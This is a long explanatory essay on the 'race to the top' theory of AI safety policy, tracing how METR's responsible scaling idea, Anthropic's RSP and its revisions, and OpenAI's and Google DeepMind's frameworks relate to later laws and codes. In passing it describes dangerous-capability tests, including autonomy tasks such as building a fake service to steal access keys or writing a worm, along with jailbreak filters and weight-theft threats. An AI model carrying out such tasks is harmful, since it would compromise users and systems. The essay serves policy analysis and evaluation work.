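# The race-to-the-top theory: how AI developers' safety practices became law and codes

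## What the race-to-the-top theory claims

The race to the top is a theory about how safety practices spread among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It holds that when one developer adopts a practice that outsiders can see, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and governments eventually require it of everyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the person most closely tied to the idea. He presents it as a counterweight to the more familiar race to the bottom, in which competitors drop precautions to move faster.

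Most of the argument concerns safety frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks from their models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published its framework, called the responsible scaling policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its main rivals at the time, followed within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (each law sets its own legal threshold). When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it wrote that the principles behind the RSP and similar policies had helped to inform those rules. This causal claim reflects well on Anthropic, and many of the people who make it work there.

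### Amodei's version

Amodei used the phrase before the RSP existed. In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Amodei (2023) called the safety measures in Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, a contribution to a "race to the top" on safety. At that point he hoped rivals would copy largely technical measures, such as red teaming, in which developers attack their own model to find its faults. On 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Amodei (2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*) applied the phrase to safety frameworks and added governments to the race, saying that companies and countries would build on each other's ideas.

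His fullest statement came three years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes several ways one careful company might improve the rest. Other companies can adopt the technical safety methods it publishes. Its detailed risk analyses give the public better material for oversight. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to adopt the same practices.

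Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a recruit accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in X. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. As in an ordinary labour market, if scarce researchers care about a practice, a rival that lacks it has to adopt it, pay more, or lose people. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens out of sight.

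Amodei is well placed to see this happen and has a lot to gain if it is true. He names no practice, rival or date in the hiring story, so outsiders cannot check it. The essay's timing also matters a little. The Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), dated it to 30 November 2026, the month Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and the company's reputation for safety can now affect its share price. The story may still be accurate, but a rival's statement that it changed a policy after losing recruits would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's account.

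Amodei also says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Still, he concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' practices, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The theory therefore gives a safety-minded company a reason to compete at the frontier, which is what its critics most object to. A fair assessment has to weigh the safety practices that other companies copy against the faster development.

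### Four effects that Anthropic hoped for

Anthropic's announcement of February 2026 is more specific, because it concerns a single policy. The RSP rested on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated capability, then stated safeguards must be in place. The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework demands stronger protection. Anthropic grouped the matching safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It hoped the policy would have four effects:

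1. Inside the company, the policy would turn safeguards into conditions for launching or training a model, so that staff would treat them as urgent.
2. Other developers would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic attached the label "race to the top" to this effect alone.
3. Reaching a threshold would produce evidence of danger, and Anthropic could use that evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
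4. By the time models reached the highest thresholds, governments would help to put in place safeguards that no single company could manage.

These hopes depend on different people. The effect on Anthropic's own staff would be worth having even if no rival read the policy. The hope for help at the highest thresholds depends on governments acting before models reach those thresholds, and a company can do little by example to make that happen. Anthropic judged that the first two effects had largely appeared and the other two largely had not.

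### Why a voluntary practice might make a law easier

The general idea of an RSP came from outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR defined an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. It credited Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, for help with the framing.

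METR argued less from competition than from practice. It wanted to make developers plan, since a company that has promised not to scale past a certain point without better security has a strong motive to get it. It also wanted the policies to serve as a "testbed" for later regulation. METR expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, while the developers ran the tests and found out which details didn't work. A regulator would then have field-tested procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. METR did not think the law should simply copy the companies' policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves.

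Legislators can much more easily require what developers already do than what none of them has tried. A legislature that wants to require dangerous-capability tests will hear that nobody knows how to run them, or that they would halt development. A company that already runs the tests and still ships products is good evidence against both objections. Such examples help much more with routine steps, such as publishing a document, than with expensive ones. A promise to stop training can stand for years without the company ever having to act on it, so a lawmaker looking for proof that stopping is workable may find none.

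Voluntary practice may also soften industry opposition to regulation. A developer that already pays for testing loses little when the law requires it, and gains if its rivals must now pay too. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, made this argument for the bill, saying that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" to level the playing field.

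Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft the RSP, set out the sequence in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Developers first promise to stop scaling when their models hit certain capability benchmarks, and to resume only after they meet safety targets. Governments see that system working and use it as the basis for binding regulation. Later, for models that might be able to seize control from people, regulators demand proof that the developer understands what is going on inside the model. Hubinger thought companies would sign up early because the strictest terms apply only to future models, and people give up possible future value more readily than value they already hold. He also thought governments were very good at handling cases where 80% of the players have committed to a standard and the other 20% are going ahead without it. The percentages are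 illustrative, but the argument depends on most companies having already committed, because extending an existing rule to the rest is politically easier than deciding what the rule should be.

Christiano was less willing to wait for that sequence. In September 2023 he endorsed a Californian proposal to make such policies compulsory. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* quotes him as saying that developers could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for spotting and reacting to early warning signs. A legal requirement would let the state hold developers to those policies. On this view, voluntary policies and legislation can advance together, each drawing on the other.

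Some readers worried that voluntary policies would take the pressure off legislators. METR revised its page in October 2023 after complaints that it might seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, and Amodei told the British summit that RSPs were a "prototype" for regulation. METR also warned that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones continued, so it proposed an escape clause. A developer that judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, could continue scaling too, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause is reasonable for a company, but it makes the policy an awkward model for legislators, who would be copying the exception into law.

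A reviewer who returned to the essay at the start of 2025 also challenged Hubinger's 80% figure. The reviewer saw no likely path to that share of companies having reasonable policies in the time available, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for the fourth safety level. The reviewer doubted that durable regulation of American companies would follow even if 80% of companies did have such policies. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his story. Laws requiring frameworks did arrive from 2025 onwards, so the reviewer was too pessimistic about whether legislation would pass. The doubt about whether laws would contain the demanding parts of Hubinger's plan is harder to dismiss.

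### Five links that can fail separately

"The race to the top worked" can mean several things, and people who disagree about it are often disagreeing about different parts. The full theory is a chain of five claims:

1. A developer originates the practice. This fails if the developer took it from a nonprofit, an academic or a government.
2. Rivals copy it. This fails if they would have done the same anyway, or if they were responding to someone else.
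3. Governments adopt it. This fails if lawmakers drew on other sources, or passed nothing.
4. The adopted rule reduces risk. This fails if companies comply on paper and behave as before.
5. The result needed a safety-focused company at the frontier. This fails if outsiders, or an ordinary company under pressure, would have produced much the same rule.

The last claim is the one that would justify Anthropic's existence. Amodei says openly in his essay that by operating in this way, the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. This claim is also the easiest to lose sight of, because evidence for the earlier claims can look like evidence for it. For example, a law might follow Anthropic's policy closely and still have turned out much the same without Anthropic.

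All five links in the chain are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. But later links can hold even if an earlier one fails. For example, if Anthropic was only the first company to adopt somebody else's idea, its adoption could still have influenced rivals and legislators.

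The origin of the RSP shows how a link can be partly true. Amodei said at the British summit that ARC had "initially suggested" such policies, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise credits METR with introducing them. But Amodei also said he had proposed the system of safety levels himself, written several drafts from scratch, and spent 10–20% of his time on the work for three months, while a co-founder spent half of theirs. A nonprofit seems to have had the general idea, and Anthropic turned it into a working company policy.

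### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that one document led to another can come from timing, shared wording, drafters' testimony and what would have happened without the first document. Timing is the easiest of these to establish and also the easiest to misuse, as events in autumn 2023 show.

Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September. On 18 December, Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a new OpenAI framework for rating models' risk from low to critical. OpenAI would stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical. Taken alone, the two dates suggest that OpenAI copied Anthropic. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic encourages that conclusion by noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months".

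Other dates complicate this. In July 2023, before the RSP, seven leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments, and OpenAI described its December framework as one way of meeting them. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the British technology secretary asked leading developers in September to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first. OpenAI then announced its coming framework in an update written for the British summit. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a minister later used Amodei's phrase in Parliament, saying that the government had secured publication of the companies' policies, "ensuring transparency and a race to the top".

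California shows more clearly that coming first does not prove influence. Wiener's press release cites a TIME magazine report of 13 September on his bill SB 294, which would require developers to practise "responsible scaling". The report appeared six days before Anthropic published its RSP, but Anthropic is unlikely to have copied the bill, given Amodei's three months of drafting. A common source is likelier, since ARC advised on the bill and Amodei credited ARC with the idea. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement issued the day Anthropic released its RSP, named Christiano among the advisers to the British government's AI taskforce. A week later, METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about RSPs, and pointed to Wiener, the British technology secretary and Anthropic. The three documents may therefore share a source rather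 than having influenced one another.

Distinctive shared wording can be better evidence of influence than timing. Any two safety documents will mention testing, but a law is unlikely to repeat a developer's unusual term, arbitrary number or peculiar order of topics by chance. Both documents could still have drawn on a common source. For example, the British government and Anthropic both wrote about "responsible" scaling, and both had access to ARC.

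Drafters can sometimes settle who influenced a text by saying which documents they used, but they have interests too. Anthropic would like the credit. A competitor may prefer to thank a nonprofit rather than a rival. A legislator whose previous bill the governor vetoed, as happened to Wiener, gains from describing the next one as merely codifying what companies already do. Testimony is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest or shares the credit. OpenAI's December 2023 framework acknowledged both the July commitments and other organisations that had published RSPs. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's example played some part, but it doesn't show how large that part was.

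Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the developer had not acted or had not existed. But one can look for near-substitutes: a proposal that predates the company's document, a government already asking for the same thing, or a comparable rule from people who had no developer's text to work from. SB 294 is a partial example. It suggests that a Californian proposal for responsible scaling did not need a published company policy first, though it does not show that the proposal could have become law without one.

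### Six elements to look for in each document

Comparing a company's policy with a law requires a fixed list of components. Without one, any two documents that mention severe risk will look alike. METR named five components of a good RSP: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. A slightly different list of six works better for comparing pledges and laws, because it separates outside checks from penalties.

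| Element | What to look for | Nearest component in METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | A document that outsiders can read | Accountability |
| Capability thresholds | A stated level of dangerous ability, with tests able to detect it | Limits, evaluation |
| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | Specific protections due at each level | Protections |
| Halting condition | A duty to stop training or deployment when safeguards are missing | Response |
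| Outside checks | Independent people who can verify compliance or challenge it | Accountability |
| Sanction for breach | A penalty the developer cannot waive | None |

METR's own illustration shows how the middle elements fit together. The threshold in this example is the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. If tests find that a model has this ability, the developer must prevent all users from getting such help and must make its security good enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. If it cannot prevent users from getting such help, it must not use the model at all, even internally. If its security is not good enough, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves. These restrictions are the halting condition. Without them, the document would leave the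 developer free to continue without the required safeguards.

A later rule can copy the structure and wording of an earlier document and still omit parts of it. A law might require every developer to publish a framework with thresholds, but let each company choose them and not specify when to stop. It could also add something the original lacked, most obviously a fine.

### Pledges, codes and statutes

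The same safety commitment has different force depending on who can enforce it and who can change it. A pledge is a company's own promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, described the RSP as protocols the company was adopting unilaterally, including a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its safety procedures. Amodei told the summit that the policy was a formal directive of the board, which ultimately answered to a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company. This gave the pledge more weight than a press release, but the company could still rewrite it, and in 2026 it withdrew the commitment to pause.

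A code of practice falls between a pledge and a statute. An official body organises or recognises it, and companies choose whether to sign. In the European Union, a developer that signs the code for general-purpose AI can use the code to show that it meets duties under the AI Act, so a voluntary signature has legal consequences. Guidance without a statute behind it is weaker. In 2023 the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offered developers a "potential menu" of safety processes and invited them to consider it.

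A statute binds every company within its scope, including those that opposed it, and usually lets a public authority punish breaches. A bill has no legal force until it passes. Wiener introduced SB 294 as an "intent bill" to gather comments, and it could not move through the legislature in that form.

Codification turns a voluntary practice into a duty under a statute or an officially recognised code. Amodei argued for it in June 2025, when he called for a national transparency standard in the New York Times. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted disclosure policies like Anthropic's, but that legal incentives might become necessary because companies could lose their reasons to disclose as their models grew more powerful.

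## Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and its rivals' versions, 2023–2024

Anthropic and METR, then named ARC Evals, both say that METR came up with the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) and Anthropic then applied it. However, Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, before METR published its own explanation of the idea on 26 September.

### METR's idea and Anthropic's adoption of it

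In the introduction to its first policy, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still credits METR with introducing the framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes the same claim. METR has an obvious reason to claim the idea, but Anthropic credited METR despite having a reason to keep the credit for itself, so the attribution is fairly safe. In October 2023, LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a topic page on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, also described RSPs as something ARC Evals had proposed and Anthropic had implemented a version of.

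The concept came from outside Anthropic, but from people with close ties to the company. Holden Karnofsky says he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company full time in January 2025. Christiano became one of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that Anthropic consults before it changes the policy.

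METR's guide offered sample language for each part of a good policy. Anthropic still had to decide which abilities counted as dangerous, how often to test for them and who would sign off on the results, but it had help with this too. It listed government proposals from Britain, the EU and the United States among its influences, and it developed its security measures with researchers whose report was forthcoming from RAND, a research institute. Many of the measures it already applied to its models overlapped with commitments it and other companies had made to the White House in July. Governments therefore had some influence on Anthropic's policy before the policy had any on them.

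METR also didn't design RSPs mainly for legislation. In October 2023 it added a statement that RSPs were designed as a first step that safety-minded companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* preserves the earlier wording of that paragraph, which called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes. METR did hope that experience with the policies would help regulators, but anyone who turns an RSP into a statute may need to add parts that a company writing rules for itself would leave out.

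### How version 1.0 worked

The first policy dealt only with catastrophes. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

Anthropic's policy treated the risks of having a model separately from the risks of using it. Even if a company refuses to release a model that can explain how to make a weapon, a thief who copies the weights can use it. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) therefore had one set of measures for training and storing a model, and another for letting anyone use it, including Anthropic's own staff.

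| Level | Dangerous abilities | Measures for training and storage | Measures for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, but too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Intensive attacks by experts that fail to extract dangerous help; automated detection of misuse |
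| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model in 2023, at ASL-2. It promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to stay one level ahead from then on. It compared this approach to building an aeroplane while flying it.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model could reach the ASL-3 threshold through either misuse or autonomy. It met the misuse threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk when people had only tools such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of that comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", so it could not excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival already sold one.

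The autonomy test was more concrete. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that would steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, or three of the five. Anthropic set the bar for passing a task this low because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved quickly.

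A model also counted as ASL-3 if it would reach either threshold after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic thought that someone could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than that, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests could not keep it from counting as ASL-3.

Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic would test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of C, the warning tests should trigger at C/6. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, to 4 × C/6, or about two thirds of C. Anthropic would therefore catch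 it before it became dangerous, if the buffer really was that large. Nobody knew how to measure the buffer reliably, and Anthropic later dropped the figure.

**What happened when a test triggered.** Anthropic set out these responses:

1. If the storage measures for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
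3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one and amend the policy before training resumed.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its storage measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

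This was the pause commitment. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Existing customers would keep their current models during a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that nobody had yet shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models they were willing to train. He thought Anthropic had something nearer to a policy on *deployment*, which assumes that the model is safe to create and test. He would also have accepted the name "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would have made the missing part more obvious.

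Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. The example given was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help with defence. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. For ordinary changes, the board had to approve the new text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it.

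### What Anthropic changed in versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy on 15 October 2024, along with a review of its first year under the policy. Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although the old text arguably required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, but no outsider had checked. Publishing the lapses still gave critics evidence to use, and the lapses show how hard it was for the company to follow even its own policy.

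The new version gave Anthropic more discretion. Anthropic moved the regular testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. It dropped the fixed buffer because it considered the science too immature to support one. It also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. Autonomous replication became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger protections, because Anthropic now believed the level of ability it had first specified did not justify ASL-3.

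Other changes arguably made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, whereas before, the model only had to avoid triggering a preset test. The company added a threshold for AI systems that could speed up AI research and promised to tell the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It also said it would commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

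In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and committed instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Two months later, it had still not described the ASL-4 safeguards it expected this threshold to require.

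The biggest change for the race to the top was to the escape clause. By version 2.2, Anthropic could consider lowering its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

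In 2023 only something like a rogue state could have triggered the clause, but now an ordinary competitor could be enough. The change is also in tension with the original rule that a rival's dangerous model did not make Anthropic's acceptable. It is easy to defend from a company's point of view, since a developer that stops alone may lose ground without making anyone safer. But it made Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on rivals adopting similar ones, so the policy that was supposed to start a race to the top could weaken if that race failed.

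### From a biological-weapons test to ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic used ASL-3 for the first time, under version 2.2 of its policy. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with only a basic technical background to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could do given full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year.

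One way to measure this is an uplift trial, in which some novices get the model, others work without it, and experts compare the results. METR notes that Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model. Anthropic also tested whether that model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems.

Suppose that novices with a new model write noticeably better plans for making a biological weapon than novices without it, but their plans still contain serious mistakes. The result doesn't show that the model can produce a working weapon, and it doesn't rule that out either. Under version 2.2, the process runs as follows:

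1. Staff write a Capability Report on the tests. To keep the model at ASL-2, they have to argue convincingly that it is well below CBRN-3. They must also show that they tested it without its safety training and with the kinds of tools a real attacker would have.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument succeeds. If it does not, Anthropic must treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.
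3. The model now needs the ASL-3 deployment standard, which covers misuse, and the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft.
4. Staff write a Safeguards Report to show that these protections work. For deployment, they need evidence from attacks by testers that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
5. The same two people decide whether the protections are good enough, and share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead.
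6. Meanwhile, staff test the model again to make sure that it doesn't need ASL-4.

The second step matters most, because it makes uncertainty about a model's danger a reason not to release it under the weaker standard. If Anthropic had needed proof of danger before acting, the imaginary model would have stayed at ASL-2.

If the safeguards are late, Anthropic can use temporary measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on some subjects. If those measures are not enough, it must withdraw the model from use or, if the risk is theft, delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place, though weak protection against misuse does not by itself require a pause.

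On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company said it had not yet determined whether the model required that standard (Anthropic, *Activating ASL3 Protections*). The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed ASL-3 either, but Anthropic had started preparing for the standard because it thought a coming model might need it (Anthropic, 2025, abstract of *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*).

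The new protections included a filter on the model's use and a limit on outbound data traffic, which Crouse describes as a way to stop anyone from stealing the entire set of weights. The filter followed a plan that Anthropic had published the previous October. Under the plan, other AI models would screen requests and answers in real time, slower and more detailed checks would run afterwards, and a team would be ready to patch any new jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Trusted users with a good reason could get different treatment.

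The activation is decent evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. Anthropic applied costly safeguards to a flagship product before it was sure they were needed, as its policy required. But the safeguards were ready at launch, so legislators can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would follow the harder half of its policy and delay a model or stop training one.

Anthropic had also changed the security standard eight days earlier, on 14 May, when version 2.2 of the policy took effect. The main revision excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic defines these as people who have standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or can request temporary access. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the threats it had in mind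 at this level did not warrant protection against either group. That may be right, but the timing was bad, because the policy was supposed to settle the standard before the company had to meet it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay posted on launch day, pointed out that all such plans remained voluntary.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared both with Anthropic's policy. METR found that all three developers used capability thresholds, promised stronger security and controls on use as models approached those thresholds, and set conditions for halting deployment and development. The 2025 version of the comparison covers twelve companies,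 most of which published their policies after the Seoul summit of May 2024.

The table compares the first versions on the first five of the six elements. None of the three had the sixth, a penalty the developer could not waive.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Capability thresholds | Safety levels, triggered by misuse or autonomy | Grades of risk from low to critical | "Critical Capability Levels" for separate dangers |
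| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | Specific measures for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Whatever brings the risk down to an acceptable grade | A range of security levels, with no firm commitment to one for each ability |
| Halting condition | Pause training or delay deployment if safeguards are missing | No deployment above medium risk; no further development above high | Present, by METR's count |
| Outside checks | Results go to the board and the trust; outside audits only an idea for ASL-4 | Mostly an intention to explore them | Mostly an intention to explore them |

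A comparison like this shows whether a framework has a component, but not how strong that component is. A promise to use a named security measure and a promise to think about security both count as "safeguards", so METR's list makes the three frameworks look more alike than they were.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed most in what they measured. Anthropic assessed a model's underlying abilities and then specified the protections. OpenAI graded the risk that remained after protections, so a model with dangerous abilities could still get an acceptable grade if OpenAI judged that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's approach left more room for judgement about which safeguards were enough. METR reports that OpenAI rated o1-preview as medium risk because it could help experts plan to carry out known biological threats. Medium was within OpenAI's limit for release.

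OpenAI's second version is closer to Anthropic's approach, in that it also separates the danger of using a model from the danger of having one. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As METR quotes it, a model that reaches High needs security controls during development and safeguards before release, while a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

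Their biological thresholds also became similar. OpenAI's High level covers models that meaningfully help novices create *known* biological or chemical threats, and both OpenAI and Anthropic consider novices with a basic technical background. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind instead considers how much extra harm to expect, at a severe scale, when people with low to medium resources have the model, compared with a baseline without generative AI. All three companies therefore use baselines that do not rise with each new generation of chatbots. If they compared each model only with the one before it, each increase in danger could look small even as the total grew.

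The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's next level concerns help for state weapons programmes. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considered including persuasive AI in 2025 but left it out, saying that researchers did not yet understand it well enough.

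The later versions did not all develop from Anthropic's example. In August 2024 METR already listed automated AI research among the abilities that developers used as thresholds. Anthropic's policy mentioned it only as a guess about ASL-4 until version 2.0 made it a formal threshold two months later. Version 2.0 also stopped classifying whole models by level and set separate thresholds for separate abilities, as Google DeepMind's framework had done in May. Anthropic gave practical reasons for these changes and did not credit a rival, but the order of events is at least as consistent with developers borrowing from one another as with everyone following Anthropic.

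### Did the rivals copy Anthropic?

Anthropic said in 2024 that its goal from the start had been to offer an example that others might draw on, and version 2.2 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP) describes the policy as a prototype for other companies. Many observers think this worked. For instance, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, although critical of the company, states that other leading developers "followed suit". *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post written about a year after the first policy, is more careful and says only that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind "each have something like an RSP", a resemblance that nobody disputes.

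The evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced OpenAI's is fairly good, since OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' RSPs and competitors seldom come much closer to admitting influence. There seems to be no comparable first-hand testimony from Google DeepMind, so the case there rests on timing and resemblance. Google DeepMind published its version eight months after Anthropic, so the timing is not strong evidence either.

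Each company also had other reasons to write a framework. OpenAI was working with ARC's tests well before Anthropic published its policy. Mowshowitz notes in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that the red teaming of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, included early versions of those tests. Anthropic had also worked with ARC to test a model similar to Claude 2. A company that tests for dangerous abilities will sooner or later have to decide what to do if it finds one, and an RSP is mostly a written answer to that question. ARC was also promoting the general idea of RSPs.

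Governments also put pressure on the companies. According to METR, several had already agreed, in the White House commitments of July 2023, to test their systems for self-replication. OpenAI faced a request from the British government before the 2023 summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to produce such documents. The two summits gave the companies a deadline and an audience, but none of this shows that the frameworks would have contained thresholds and halting conditions without Anthropic.

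Anthropic's rivals probably took the structure of their frameworks from METR, or from the same discussions around METR, rather than from Anthropic's wording. The frameworks' content is better evidence of influence than their dates. All three share the parts in METR's outline, which are defining the dangerous ability, testing for it, preparing protections, and stopping if the protections are not ready. The most distinctive feature of Anthropic's policy was its system of AI Safety Levels, modelled on biosafety laboratories. If rivals had worked mainly from Anthropic's text, one would expect some trace of that system in theirs. But OpenAI used risk grades and Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels, neither of which followed the biosafety model.

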